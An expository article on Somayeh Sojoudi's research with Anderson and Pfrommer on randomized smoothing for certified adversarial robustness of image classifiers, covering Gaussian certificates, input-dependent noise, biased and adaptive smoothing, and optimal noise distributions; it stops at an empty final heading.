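# Somayeh Sojoudi's research on randomized smoothing for certified adversarial robustness

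## How randomized smoothing certifies a classifier

Randomized smoothing turns a classifier, usually a neural network, into a second classifier that has a proof of stability for each answer. The proof gives a distance, and no change to the input smaller than that distance can alter the answer. Such proofs are useful against adversarial perturbations, which are small changes to an input, often too faint for a person to notice, chosen to make a classifier give a wrong answer. Most defences against them are heuristic, and stronger attacks have broken many that looked sound. A proof covers every attack within its distance, including attacks not yet invented.

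Somayeh Sojoudi of the University of California, Berkeley, published three changes to the method in 2022 and 2023 with Brendon Anderson, then her doctoral student, and his Berkeley colleague Samuel Pfrommer. In *Certified Robustness via Locally Biased Randomized Smoothing* (2022), Anderson and Sojoudi use nearby training data to bias the noise the method adds. In *Towards Optimal Randomized Smoothing* (2022), all three researchers search for the best noise distribution at each input, and in *Projected Randomized Smoothing for Certified Adversarial Robustness* (2023), they smooth in fewer dimensions to certify a larger volume of inputs. They say their motive is control, where a learned model inside a safety-critical system needs rigorous guarantees. In his dissertation, *Provably Robust Machine Learning through Structure-Aware Computation* (2024), which Sojoudi supervised, Anderson names autonomous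 driving, healthcare and power systems as safety-critical settings.

### Scores, lengths and radii

A classifier receives an image as a list of d numbers. A soft classifier gives each class a score. Here the scores lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1, and the classifier predicts the class with the highest score.

A norm measures the size of a perturbation by assigning a length to a list of numbers. The standard certificate uses the ℓ2 norm, or ordinary Euclidean length, which is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, explain that for images whose values run from 0 to 1, a perturbation of length 1 could change a single pixel by the full 255 brightness steps, or 1,000 pixels by 8 steps each.

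A certified radius at an input x is a distance within which provably no perturbation changes the prediction. The radius that smoothing certifies is a lower bound on the distance to the nearest change of prediction, and the true distance may well be larger.

### The Gaussian certificate

Randomized smoothing builds a smoothed classifier g from any base classifier f. It adds independent Gaussian noise with mean zero and standard deviation σ to each of the d numbers in an input x, then runs f on the noisy copy to get a score for each class. It repeats this many times, averages the scores for each class, and predicts the class with the highest average. The smoothed classifier is g(x) = E[f(x + ε)], with ε drawn from N(0, σ²I). Cohen and colleagues use a base classifier that outputs only a label, which is equivalent to a score of 1 for that class and 0 for the rest, so the averages are the probabilities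 that f picks each class under noise. The radius formula is the same for graded scores.

Write p_A for the highest average score at x and p_B for the second highest. The prediction stays the same for every perturbation with ℓ2 norm below

r = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard Gaussian's cumulative distribution function. It converts a probability into a number of standard deviations, so 0.5 becomes 0, 0.9 becomes about 1.28 and 0.1 becomes about −1.28. With σ = 0.5 and scores of 0.9 and 0.1, the radius is 0.25 × 2.56, or about 0.64. With the same σ, scores of 0.6 and 0.4 give a radius of about 0.13, and scores of 0.99 and 0.01 give about 1.16.

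The formula holds because each class's average score changes slowly as the input moves. If the centre of a wide Gaussian moves a little, the new distribution overlaps heavily with the old one, so an average taken over it cannot jump. After Φ⁻¹ is applied, each class's average score changes by at most 1/σ per unit of distance (its Lipschitz constant is 1/σ). A perturbation δ can therefore lower the top class's transformed score by at most ‖δ‖/σ and raise the runner-up's by at most the same amount. The top class stays ahead as long as 2‖δ‖/σ is smaller than the gap between the two transformed scores, and solving for ‖δ‖ gives r.

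Cohen and colleagues proved the result differently, by finding the base classifier that a given perturbation would damage most among all those consistent with the observed scores. That classifier divides the input space with a flat boundary perpendicular to the perturbation. Since f might be that classifier, the scores alone cannot justify a larger ball. Real networks tend to do better than this worst case. When the team attacked a smoothed ImageNet classifier, it found a successful perturbation within 1.5 times the certified radius for 17% of the inputs it tried, and within twice the radius for 53%.

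### Estimating the scores by sampling

When f is a neural network, the averages can't be computed exactly because they run over infinitely many noisy copies of the input. Cohen and colleagues estimate them in two stages. They use 100 noisy copies to pick out the likely top class, then 100,000 fresh ones to put a lower confidence bound on that class's probability. They assume the runner-up has all the remaining probability, which simplifies the formula for the radius to σΦ⁻¹(bound). If the bound is one half or less, the procedure abstains. The formula is proven for g, but the bound is estimated from a sample and can be wrong. They set the permitted failure rate α at 0.001, so each run has at most a 0.1% chance of returning a radius that is too large.

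Sampling also limits the radius. If all 100,000 noisy copies get the same label, the best available lower bound on p_A is α^(1/n), here about 0.99993, and the radius is roughly 3.8σ however far the input is from any boundary. Adding samples raises this limit very slowly.

The shortcut for the runner-up certifies nothing when the leader's score is below one half, even if every rival is far behind. Delattre, Caillon and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing*, bound the leader and its rivals separately. All the bounds must then hold at once. Dividing α by the number of classes safely ensures this, but it makes each bound loose on a thousand-class problem. Delattre and colleagues tighten the bounds somewhat by pooling the classes that rarely appear in the sample into one group. They also show by counterexample that splitting α in two, regardless of the number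 of classes, can give a false confidence level. Graded scores need different bounds (Hoeffding or empirical Bernstein), because the binomial bound that Cohen and colleagues use applies only to counts of labels.

Prediction is much faster without a certificate. On ImageNet with 2019 hardware, predicting from 100 noisy copies took 0.15 seconds, while a full certification took 110 seconds. The classifier abstained on 12% of inputs with 100 copies and on 1% with 10,000. Cohen and colleagues note that an attacker can still force abstentions, though not wrong answers, by staying just inside the certified radius and pushing the top two classes close to a tie.

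### Certified accuracy on ImageNet

Smoothed classifiers are usually evaluated by certified accuracy at a radius, the share of test inputs that the classifier labels correctly and certifies to at least that radius. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, Cohen and colleagues reached 49% at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5, 37% at 1.0 and 19% at 2.0, measured on 500 test images. At the time, only smoothing had produced certificates at that scale. It treats the network as a black box, whereas competing methods had to analyze the network's layers. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022), a survey from Sojoudi's group, also attributes the method's scalability to its statistical nature.

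Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025), in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, report a higher figure, 64.4% at radius 0.5, for a pipeline in which a diffusion model removes the noise and a large pretrained classifier labels the cleaned image. That run used σ = 0.5. Their ImageNet comparison includes no run at σ = 0.25, which Cohen and colleagues found best for this radius, and it uses 10,000 noisy copies per image, compared with 100,000 in the older work. The real gain since 2019 is therefore probably larger than fifteen points.

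### The conflict over the noise level

Increasing σ does not always increase the certified radius, even though σ multiplies it. If the decision boundary were flat and the scores exact, a larger σ would lower p_A by just enough to cancel the gain, and r would equal the distance to the boundary at any noise level. In practice, boundaries curve and scores are estimated from finite samples, so the best σ differs between inputs, but a single σ has to serve them all. An input in a narrow pocket of its class, close to a boundary, needs little noise, because widely spread noise reaches into the neighbouring class and flips the prediction. An input deep inside a broad region is limited by the finite-sample ceiling of 3.8σ, so more noise could give it a larger radius.

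A large σ reduces accuracy. In figures from Súkeník, Kuvshinov and Günnemann (2022), raising σ from 0.12 to 1.00 cut the accuracy of standard smoothing from 81% to 47% and increased abstentions from 4% to 29%. Some classes lose more than others. In earlier experiments they cite on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, accuracy on cats dropped from 67% to 22% over the same range of σ, while accuracy on ships was still 68% at the end. A class's region shrinks as the noise grows if other classes surround it, which seems to be the case for cats. A smaller σ, however, limits the radius that can be certified. In Sun and colleagues' ImageNet run, σ = 0.5 certifies nothing at radius 2.0, while σ = 1.0 still certifies 24%.

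### Why noise chosen for each input can void the proof

The obvious remedy is to choose σ separately for each input. In *Data-Dependent Randomized Smoothing*, Alfarra, Bibi and colleagues (2020) do this by gradient ascent on the radius formula, using noisy copies of x to estimate the slope with respect to σ, until they find a σ that gives x a large radius. But the formula assumes that x and x + δ are smoothed with the same noise, because the bound of 1/σ on the function's rate of change holds for a function smoothed with one σ everywhere. At test time, the search chooses σ again for the perturbed input, so the certificate at x doesn't apply to the classifier actually in use.

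Súkeník and colleagues give a counterexample in the plane. The base classifier returns class 1 inside the unit disc around the origin and class 0 everywhere else. At the point (50, 0), the computed radius keeps growing as σ increases, so a long enough search certifies class 0 within a radius well beyond 50, which includes the origin. But a search that starts at the origin with σ = 0.25 moves towards smaller σ and predicts class 1.

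One might hope that such clashes need contrived examples, or that a modest variation in σ does no harm. In high dimensions it does. The length of a Gaussian noise vector in N dimensions concentrates tightly around σ√N, so two clouds with the same centre and slightly different σ occupy almost separate shells. A base classifier could give one label on one shell and another label on the other. Súkeník and colleagues turn this into a bound. When x uses σ₀ and the perturbed input uses a smaller σ₁, an argument from the scores alone certifies nothing, at any distance, if

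σ₁/σ₀ < √(1 − 2√(−log(1 − p_A)/N)).

With a slightly sharper version of the bound, the limit for p_A = 0.999 is 0.953 on CIFAR-10 and 0.994 on ImageNet. A CIFAR-10 image with that score and σ = 0.5 has a certified radius above 1 under constant noise. Under varying noise, a radius of 1 requires every input within that distance to use a σ of at least about 0.477, and in practice the levels must be even closer together.

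Their own scheme works within the limit. It increases σ with the average distance from x to its 20 nearest training images, but by only 1 or 2% per unit of distance. The certificates are sound. On CIFAR-10 and the handwritten digits of MNIST, the scheme did better than constant noise at σ = 0.12 and 0.25 but generally worse at 0.50. Numerical instability prevented its use on ImageNet.

### Repairs by memory and by locally constant noise

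Another solution is to keep σ constant inside each certified ball. In a later version of their work, Alfarra and colleagues acknowledge the flaw and add a memory that stores every input the system has classified, along with its prediction and certified ball. If a new input falls inside a stored ball whose label differs from the new prediction, the system gives the input the stored label and a radius that keeps its ball inside the stored one. If the input falls outside such a ball but the two balls overlap, the system shrinks the new one. As a result, no two certified balls with different labels can intersect.

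The drawback is that the classifier depends on the order of its inputs. Súkeník and colleagues object that an attacker could exploit this order, that storage grows with use, and that two devices running the same model would need to synchronise their memories to keep their certificates from contradicting each other. Alfarra and colleagues reply in effect that they never saw a clash in their experiments. This is weak evidence because test images lie so far apart that, by Súkeník and colleagues' estimate, one could give all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images a radius of 4 or 5 without creating an overlap. Such radii would be larger than any published result but meaningless. When the guarantee depends on the memory, the Gaussian formula no longer justifies the radii it produces.

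Sun and colleagues keep σ locally constant without a memory. A second smoothed classifier chooses σ from a short list, such as 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0, and that choice is certified in the usual way. If the choice is stable within R_σ and the label at that σ is stable within R_c, the final radius is the smaller of the two. The failure rates add, so each stage gets half of α. They checked the proofs in Lean, a proof assistant. The high-dimensional limit concerns pairs of inputs with different noise levels, so it does not restrict this certificate, which never covers such a pair. The order of inputs no longer matters either, but the method is slower, taking 22.6 seconds per CIFAR-10 image against 14.1 for standard smoothing.

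What the extra freedom buys is less clear. The gains that Sun and colleagues headline on ImageNet, such as 8.6% at radius 0.5, are relative improvements over Multiscale, an earlier scheme that also varies the noise by input. Fixed noise is the harder comparison. Their certified accuracies on ImageNet, in percent, are:

| Noise | Radius 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, σ = 0.5 | 74.4 | 64.4 | 52.4 | 34.8 | 0.0 |
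| Fixed, σ = 1.0 | 56.0 | 47.8 | 37.4 | 29.4 | 24.0 |
| Multiscale | 75.0 | 55.8 | 41.0 | 30.8 | 25.2 |
| Dual smoothing | 74.0 | 60.6 | 48.0 | 33.6 | 17.0 |

Dual smoothing has lower certified accuracy than fixed noise of 0.5 at every listed radius up to 1.5, even though only the dual smoothing classifier had extra fine-tuning. At a radius of 2.0, it has lower certified accuracy than fixed noise of 1.0. Its advantage is that a single system keeps some certified accuracy across the whole range of radii, while each fixed noise level loses a lot at one end.

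## Smoothing with noise biased by nearby training data

For each input, Anderson and Sojoudi shift the mean of the noise away from zero, in a direction based on nearby training data and by at most a fixed amount. Schemes that vary σ change how widely the noise spreads but keep its mean at zero.

### What zero-mean noise cannot do

Two propositions motivate the method. The first applies when the noise has the same distribution at every input. If the base classifier's scores change by at most L per unit of distance, the smoothed scores also change by at most L per unit of distance, and possibly less. This is because adding the same noise vector to two inputs does not change the distance between them, so their scores differ by at most L times that distance for every draw, and therefore on average.

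The second proposition is that zero-mean noise cannot change a linear classifier, even if the noise varies from input to input. When the scores are Ax + b, averaging over the noise adds A times its mean, which is zero, so standard smoothing cannot correct a misplaced linear boundary.

Anderson and Sojoudi conclude that standard smoothing uses smoothness as a proxy for robustness, and that smoothness is a poor proxy. If smoother classifiers were always more robust, the best classifier would give every input the same answer, which is what Gaussian smoothing produces as σ goes to infinity.

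Nobody uses that much noise, so the argument depends on what happens at ordinary noise levels. In *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing*, Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues (2021) prove that a class whose region fits inside a ball of radius R vanishes once σ exceeds R√(c/d), where c is the number of classes and d the number of dimensions. Images with pixel values between 0 and 1 all fit in a ball of radius √d/2. With two classes, a class confined to that ball has no certifiable points once σ passes about 0.71, whatever the resolution of the images. A real network's class regions can extend far beyond any real image, so this result doesn't predict when a given class will disappear. Unbounded regions can also shrink, though. With two classes, any region that fits inside a cone narrower than a half-space shrinks away from the cone's tip as σ grows.

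The team's measurements on CIFAR-10 show the tradeoff more directly. Among correctly classified images, the average certified radius rises steadily from 0.34 at σ = 0.12 to 1.80 at σ = 3. But fewer images are classified correctly as σ grows, so if misclassified images count as zero, the average peaks at 0.51 around σ = 0.5 and falls to 0.32 at σ = 3.

This supports a limited form of Anderson and Sojoudi's conclusion. Up to σ = 0.5, more smoothing raised the average radius with errors included, so smoothness is a useful proxy over part of the range, but it fails as a goal in itself. Smoothness is also still necessary for proofs, including their own certificate for nonlinear classifiers.

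### Choosing the push

Let g now stand for the base classifier's score in a problem with two classes, + and −. The prediction is + when the score is positive. In the linear case, g(x) = aᵀx + b, and averaging the score over noise with mean m gives g(x) + aᵀm, which depends on the mean of the noise but not its spread.

If the true class of x is +, the best noise makes aᵀm as large as possible. Without a limit on m, aᵀm could grow indefinitely, so Anderson and Sojoudi require the length of m to be at most α. The largest possible gain is then α‖a‖*, where ‖a‖* is the dual norm of a, the largest inner product of a with any vector of length one. For Euclidean length, the dual norm is also Euclidean length, and the best m points in the direction of a. For the ℓ∞ norm, which measures a perturbation by its largest absolute entry, the dual norm is the sum of the absolute entries of a. If the true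 class is −, the best m is the negative of the best m for +.

The true class is of course what the classifier is meant to find out. The method substitutes the label ŷ(x), equal to +1 or −1, of the stored training point nearest to x in Euclidean distance. The new score is

g_α(x) = g(x) + α ŷ(x) ‖a‖*.

A fixed shift achieves the optimum, so the method doesn't need random noise, sampling or an allowance for a failed estimate. Unlike the memory scheme of Alfarra and colleagues, it also keeps the stored points the same during use, so its answers don't depend on the order of the inputs.

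The formula keeps the base classifier's answer when x is more than α from that classifier's boundary, where the distance is |g(x)|/‖a‖*. If the distance is less than α, the method uses the label of the nearest stored point. As α grows, the band around the boundary widens until it covers every input, and the method becomes a nearest-neighbour classifier. Anderson and Sojoudi argue that this is a better limit than the constant classifier, citing earlier work which shows that nearest-neighbour classifiers are accurate and certifiably robust when the classes are reasonably well separated.

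### The certificate for a linear classifier

Let x_i be the stored point nearest to x. Anderson and Sojoudi's Theorem 6 guarantees the prediction at x against every perturbation whose norm is below the smaller of two quantities:

- |g_α(x)| / ‖a‖*
- the minimum, over stored points x_j with the opposite label to x_i, of (‖x − x_j‖₂² − ‖x − x_i‖₂²) / (2‖x_i − x_j‖*)

The first is the distance from x to the shifted boundary. The second is the distance from x to the plane halfway between x_i and the most threatening point of the other class. The label of the nearest training point cannot change before an input crosses that plane, so the noise has the same bias for every input in the certified ball. The method therefore avoids the flaw that invalidates certificates when the noise changes inside the ball. Sun and colleagues later used the same technique in their dual smoothing method.

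An example in the plane shows the benefits and drawbacks of the push. It uses Euclidean length, α = 0.5 and g(x) = x₁, so the base boundary is the vertical axis. The stored points are (1, 0) with label + and (−3, 0) with label −.

At the input (0.5, 0), the base classifier predicts + with a radius of 0.5. The nearest stored point is (1, 0), so the score rises from 0.5 to 1, and the first quantity is 1. The second quantity is (3.5² − 0.5²)/(2 × 4) = 1.5. The certified radius is therefore 1, twice the original 0.5.

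At (−0.2, 0) the base classifier predicts −. The nearest stored point is still (1, 0), so the score becomes −0.2 + 0.5 = 0.3 and the prediction flips to +, with a certified radius of 0.3. If the true class is −, the method has changed a correct prediction into a certified wrong one. Anderson and Sojoudi accept such sacrifices as unavoidable, because moving a boundary away from some points brings it closer to others.

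If the negative point is at (−1, 0) instead, the first quantity at (0.5, 0) is still 1, but the second is (1.5² − 0.5²)/(2 × 2) = 0.5. The radius is the same as before smoothing, and no choice of α can increase it, because the plane halfway between the two points now coincides with the base boundary. The method helps only where the boundary implied by the stored points differs from the base classifier's.

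### Nonlinear classifiers

For a nonlinear score, the average over noise depends on more than the mean. Anderson and Sojoudi replace g near x with its tangent, g(x) + ∇g(x)ᵀε, and average that. The result is

g_α(x) = g(x) + α ŷ(x) ‖∇g(x)‖*.

The formula is better understood as a new classifier built from the old score, its gradient and the nearest label. It is no longer the average of the model over noise, and the tangent is a good approximation only for small pushes. With the ℓ∞ norm, it approximates the score the base classifier would give after a reversed version of the fast gradient sign method, a one-step attack. The reversed version moves every pixel by α in the direction that favours the nearest label, rather than the direction that harms the prediction.

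The certificate, Theorem 8, doesn't depend on the approximation being good. It does require the gradient to change gradually, by at most L per unit of distance. A perturbation δ can then change g_α by at most (αL + ‖∇g(x)‖*)‖δ‖ + L‖δ‖², as long as the nearest label stays the same. Part of this bound comes from the slope at x, part from the curvature of g, and the αL term from the change in the size of the push. Setting the bound equal to |g_α(x)| and solving the quadratic gives

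r_base = [√((αL + ‖∇g(x)‖*)² + 4L|g_α(x)|) − (αL + ‖∇g(x)‖*)] / (2L).

The certified radius is the smaller of r_base and the halfway-plane distance from the linear case. When L goes to zero, Theorem 6 returns.

Curvature limits how much the push helps. Suppose the score is 0.5, the gradient has size 1, L is 1, and the nearest label agrees with the prediction. Then r_base is 0.37 without a push and 0.5 with α = 0.5. For a linear classifier with the same score and slope, it would go from 0.5 to 1. r_base stays below ‖∇g(x)‖*/L, which is 1 in this example, however large α becomes.

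Most image networks have no such L. They use rectified linear units (ReLUs), which pass positive values through and set negative ones to zero, so the gradient jumps wherever a unit switches on or off. A network with smooth units would satisfy the assumption, but a single L that holds everywhere could be very large for a deep network, which would make the radii small. Anderson and Sojoudi note that local values of L would give stronger bounds but are difficult to compute.

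### Certificates on spirals, attacks on images

The abstract of the 2022 paper reports larger certified radii and better accuracy on synthetic data, MNIST and CIFAR-10. The certified radii come from the synthetic data, while the image experiments measure only accuracy under particular attacks.

The synthetic data consists of two interleaved spirals, and the base classifier is a linear support vector machine, which separates classes with a straight line. Theorem 6 applies exactly. As α rose from zero, accuracy increased, and so did the average certified radius in both the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms, whether or not misclassified points counted as zero. Standard smoothing did not move the line. This test is about as favourable to the biased method as one could design, since a line fits spirals badly and a nearest-neighbour rule fits them well.

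For MNIST, Anderson and Sojoudi trained a convolutional ReLU network to separate eights from other digits, with equal numbers of each. They stored only ten training images. They then attacked with projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes small steps along the gradient while staying within a set distance of the original image. At ℓ2 distances of 0.5 and 1, Gaussian smoothing helped when σ was small, but its accuracy soon fell towards 50%, the level of guessing, as σ grew. The biased method settled at the accuracy of the ten-image nearest-neighbour rule. With σ fixed at 0.05 and α at 10, the biased method also kept its accuracy for longer as the attack distance grew to 3. A push of 10 is more than three times as long as the largest attack, so the small-noise reasoning behind the formula can hardly explain this result.

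The attacks probably explain part of the nearest-neighbour rule's robustness, and Anderson and Sojoudi concede that they may. PGD computed its perturbations against the base network, and a perturbation designed to fool one model often does little to a very different one. An attacker who knew the stored images could instead push an input towards the plane halfway between two images with different labels, where the nearest label changes. The experiment did not test this attack.

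The Gaussian baseline may also have been weak. Anderson and Sojoudi don't mention training the network on noisy images, a usual part of Gaussian smoothing. In CIFAR-10 tests by Mohapatra and colleagues at σ = 0.12, such training narrowed the range of accuracy by class from 0–100% to 67–94%. Anderson's dissertation repeats the comparison of the two methods on CIFAR-10 and reaches the same conclusions as on MNIST, though with lower accuracies and greater sensitivity to attack.

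### A restrictive form

The method handles only two classes, and it must keep training data in memory and search it for every prediction. Storing more points should make the nearest label more reliable, but it also tends to bring points of the opposite class closer, which reduces the halfway-plane distance. Anderson and Sojoudi list a multiclass version, other ways of choosing the direction, and lower memory use as future work.

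In 2025, Anderson himself criticised the design in *Certifiably Robust Input-Dependent Randomized Smoothing via Lipschitz Standard Deviation Networks*, written with Bergstrom and Sager, for relying on stored data and forcing the smoothing into a "restrictive functional form". The data determine only the sign of the push, and the rest depends on the gradient and α.

As an alternative, they return to zero-mean Gaussian noise and train a small neural network to choose σ for each input. The network has a minimum output σ_min and a Lipschitz constant s, which limits how fast σ can vary. They prove that each class's average score, after the Φ⁻¹ transformation, still changes at a bounded rate. They then derive a radius from that bound in the same way as the standard certificate, which is the special case where σ is constant.

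On MNIST, Bergstrom and colleagues report that the method matches the accuracy of small fixed noise on clean images and the certified accuracy of σ = 1 at large radii. Those results are hard to reconcile with the stated settings. For typical dimensions, their bound on the rate is roughly (1 + s√(2d))/σ_min, which exceeds 30 with s = 0.5, σ_min = 0.65 and MNIST's 784 pixels. Since they also keep every score at least 10⁻⁷ away from 0 and 1, no certified radius could be larger than about 0.15. Radii comparable to those of σ = 1 would need a noise network whose output barely varies, and the experiment would then provide little evidence about the value of varying σ. The √d in the bound reflects the penalty in high dimensions that Súkeník, Kuvshinov and Günnemann describe in *Intriguing Properties of Input-Dependent Randomized Smoothing*. Bergstrom and colleagues leave the behaviour in higher dimensions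 and tests on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet to future work.

### Adaptive smoothing

Sojoudi's group had by then replaced the nearest-neighbour rule in the biased method with a robust network. *Improving the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-Off of Classifiers via Adaptive Smoothing* (Bai, Anderson and colleagues, 2024) identifies the rule as the method's bottleneck. On CIFAR-10, such rules reach only about 35% accuracy on clean images, while a network trained on attacked images can reach 50% under attack.

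To handle many classes, they first applied the biased formula to each class separately. They then tested several alternatives to the gradient factor and found that a constant worked best, and that mixing probabilities worked better than mixing raw scores. What remains is a weighted average of two networks' probabilities for each class:

(1 − w) · p_standard + w · p_robust.

The standard network is accurate but easy to attack. Despite its name, the method adds no noise unless the robust network is itself a smoothed classifier.

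The certificate applies when w is at least one half. Under attack, the standard network can at worst move from no support for the right class to full support for a wrong one, which contributes 1 − w against the right answer. If the robust network keeps its top class ahead by at least (1 − w)/w throughout a ball, the mixture gives the same answer as the robust network everywhere in that ball. At w = 0.8 the required lead is 0.25, and at w = 0.6 it is 0.67. If each of the robust network's class probabilities changes by at most K per unit of distance, and its lead at x is m, the certified radius is

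(w·m + w − 1) / (2wK).

With a lead of 0.9 and w = 0.8, this gives 0.325/K, compared with 0.45/K for the robust network alone. The mixture can't gain certified accuracy from this argument, because it gives the same answer as the robust network wherever the certificate holds. Any extra accuracy comes from inputs that have no certificate.

It gains accuracy there because robust networks tend to have low confidence when they are wrong. In one CIFAR-10 test, the robust network's average lead was 0.77 on attacked images it got right, but only 0.43 on clean images it got wrong. The standard network's lead on clean images it got right was 0.98. The standard network can therefore correct many of the robust network's mistakes on clean images, while the robust network usually determines the result under attack.

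In the full system, a third network sets w for each input. It takes internal features of both classifiers as input and learns to favour the robust one when an image looks attacked. The certificate for a fixed w covers this version only if the designer also keeps w above a fixed minimum of at least one half. Bai and colleagues suggest such a minimum for users who need a guarantee, but their best-known results are measurements under attack.

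Those measurements use AutoAttack, a set of four strong attacks, and allow each pixel to change by up to 8 of its 255 brightness steps. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the adaptive system classified 85.21% of clean images correctly and 38.72% under attack. Its robust network alone scored 75.22% and 42.67%, so the system gained about ten points on clean images and lost about four under attack. On CIFAR-10, where the robust network was already accurate, the system raised clean accuracy from 93.25% to 95.23% and lowered accuracy under attack from 70.69% to 68.06%.

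This is a much harder test than the one in 2022, because the attacks could use the gradients of the whole system, including the network that chooses w. For smaller versions of the system, Bai and colleagues also tried an attack designed to push w down, and it reduced accuracy little more than ordinary AutoAttack did. But the result depends on which attacks were used to train the third network. In another CIFAR-100 experiment, training it on PGD attacks that ignored its own gradients left 23.54% accuracy under AutoAttack. Training it on AutoAttack's gradient-based attacks raised this to 32.94%, but lowered accuracy on clean images by three points.

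## Searching for the best noise distribution at each input

In *Towards Optimal Randomized Smoothing*, Anderson, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2022) ask which noise distribution at each input would give the largest average certified radius. They let the whole distribution vary, including its shape. The paper, presented at an ICML 2022 workshop on formal verification, is mostly theory, with a small experiment in two dimensions.

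### The goal

A smoothing scheme μ assigns a noise distribution μ(x) to every input x. The noise stays within a fixed bounded set X around zero, which in the experiment is a square with side length 10. For an input x with true label y, let r(x, y) be the distance from x to the nearest input that the smoothed classifier does not label y. If the classifier mislabels x, r is zero. The goal is to choose μ to maximize the average of r over the data.

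Finding the noise distribution that maximises the radius r at each input is intractable, because it means choosing a separate distribution for each of infinitely many inputs. Even when these distributions are known, computing r requires finding the closest misclassified input. That problem is nonconvex, so a search can stop at a misclassified input farther away and overestimate r. Anderson and colleagues instead maximise a lower bound on r.

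### From a radius to a score

The bound requires the noise to change gradually with the input. Many input-dependent certificates are invalid because they don't meet this condition. The bound assumes that each of the base classifier's scores changes by at most L per unit of distance, and that the noise distribution changes by at most K per unit in total variation, the sum of the absolute differences in probability over all noise values.

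Moving an input by a distance t then affects a smoothed score in two ways. The base classifier receives shifted copies, which changes the score by at most Lt. The copies also come from a different distribution, which changes the score by at most Kt because no score exceeds 1. The Lipschitz constant of the smoothed scores is therefore at most C = L + K. This bound can be larger than L, so the method may make a classifier less smooth.

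As in the Gaussian certificate, the radius is at least the gap between the top two scores divided by twice their maximum rate of change, here 2C. The identity of the runner-up depends on the noise, which complicates the search, so Anderson and colleagues assume it has all the score that the correct class leaves. This gives

r ≥ (2 · score − 1) / (2C).

The score is an average over the noise, so it is linear in the noise distribution's probabilities. When C is fixed, maximising the bound means maximising the average score of the correct class.

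### What the bound gives away

When L is hard to compute, Anderson and colleagues suggest first smoothing the base classifier with Gaussian noise. They take the resulting constant, √(2/π)/σ, from *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (Salman, Li and colleagues, 2019). With σ = 1 and the same noise at every input, C is about 0.80, and a score of 0.9 certifies a radius of 0.8/1.6, or 0.50. The Gaussian formula gives 1.28 for the same score. Even a perfect score of 1 certifies a radius of only 1/(2C), or about 0.63σ, while the Gaussian radius has no upper limit when the scores are exact.

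That ceiling is half as high as it could be because the constant √(2/π) is twice as large as necessary. A Gaussian-smoothed score changes fastest when the base classifier gives 1 on one side of a plane through the input and 0 on the other. Only one side contributes to the change, but the derivation of √(2/π) counts both. An appendix to *Your Diffusion Model is Secretly a Certifiably Robust Classifier* (2024) derives the tighter value, 1/√(2π), or about 0.40 for σ = 1. With this value, a score of 0.9 certifies a radius of 1.00, and the ceiling rises to 1.25σ.

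The remaining loss comes from using raw scores. A Gaussian-smoothed score can change at the maximum rate of 0.40 only when it equals one half, and it must change more slowly as it approaches 1. The standard certificate uses this by applying Φ⁻¹ to the scores first, but that step is specific to Gaussian noise, so a search over all distributions cannot use it.

### A linear program for each data point

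The limit C applies to every pair of inputs, so it is hard to enforce directly. Anderson and colleagues replace it with limits on the slope of each smoothed score. That slope has two parts: the base classifier's slope, averaged over the noise, and a part that comes from the noise density changing as the input moves. They require a smooth density, reserve some of C for changes in the density, and use the rest to limit each entry of the average slope.

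For Euclidean length, they divide this remainder by √d, because a vector with d entries of equal size is √d times as long as each entry is large. On CIFAR-10, where d is 3,072, this makes each limit about 55 times tighter. The benefit is that every limit is linear in the noise distribution.

The limits should hold at every input, but Anderson and colleagues impose them only at the data points. This lets them search separately at each point for the distribution on X that gives the correct class the highest average score, subject to the slope limits there. For any other input, they mix the distributions found at the data points, giving more weight to those from nearer points.

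Each problem is a semi-infinite linear program. Like an ordinary linear program, it has finitely many constraints, but its unknown is a distribution over infinitely many noise values. The dual, a companion problem that bounds the original, has one unknown for each of the original's constraints and one constraint for each noise value. With two classes in two dimensions, the dual has only ten unknowns, and a solver can handle its constraints by checking them on a grid.

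The dual problem's optimal value is never below the original problem's, but in infinite-dimensional problems it can be strictly higher. The dual's value would then be a score that no noise distribution achieves, and the radius computed from it would be too large. Anderson and colleagues prove that the two values are equal whenever some distribution satisfies the constraints.

They call this result nontrivial, but it is close to a known one. *A survey of semidefinite programming approaches to the generalized problem of moments* (De Klerk and Laurent, 2018) gives the same equality for problems over probability distributions on a closed, bounded set, when the functions are continuous and the constraints are equations. Anderson and colleagues state that their 2022 results extend to ReLU networks, but the limiting step in their proof relies on continuous gradients, and the gradients of ReLU networks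 jump. A grid avoids this difficulty by turning the problem into an ordinary linear program, for which the two values always agree. It is also safe, since restricting the noise to grid points can only lower the best score.

### Experiments in the plane

The experiment uses an untrained three-layer ReLU network with random weights, two inputs, two outputs and 10 neurons per hidden layer. The network misclassifies both data points, (3, 0) and (−3, 0), which have label 2. Gaussian smoothing with σ = 0.5 rounds off the decision boundary but still misclassifies them. Anderson and colleagues then optimise over Gaussians truncated to the square and interpolate between the two solutions. The resulting classifier labels both points correctly and leaves the rest of the boundary largely unchanged.

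This shows that the optimisation can move a boundary where standard smoothing can't. It provides little evidence about accuracy on new data, because the search used the labels of the two test points.

In an appendix, they solve the dual on a grid of 100 × 100 noise values. For an input at the origin with label 1, the best noise is visibly non-Gaussian and concentrates in the region where the network predicts class 1. They then compare the optimised bound with the Gaussian radius at randomly sampled inputs with label 1, setting C to √(2/π)/σ for each σ. On average, Gaussian smoothing certifies more at low σ, while the optimised noise certifies more at high σ.

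Anderson and colleagues attribute the result at low σ to using a single C for the whole input space. They take the result at high σ as evidence that well-chosen noise can keep radii large where Gaussian noise flattens the scores. But the bound equals (score − ½)/C, and 1/C is 1.25σ, so the bound grows in proportion to σ whenever the optimised score stays constant. That growth is real only if the smoothed classifier actually satisfies the smaller C.

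### Where the guarantee fails

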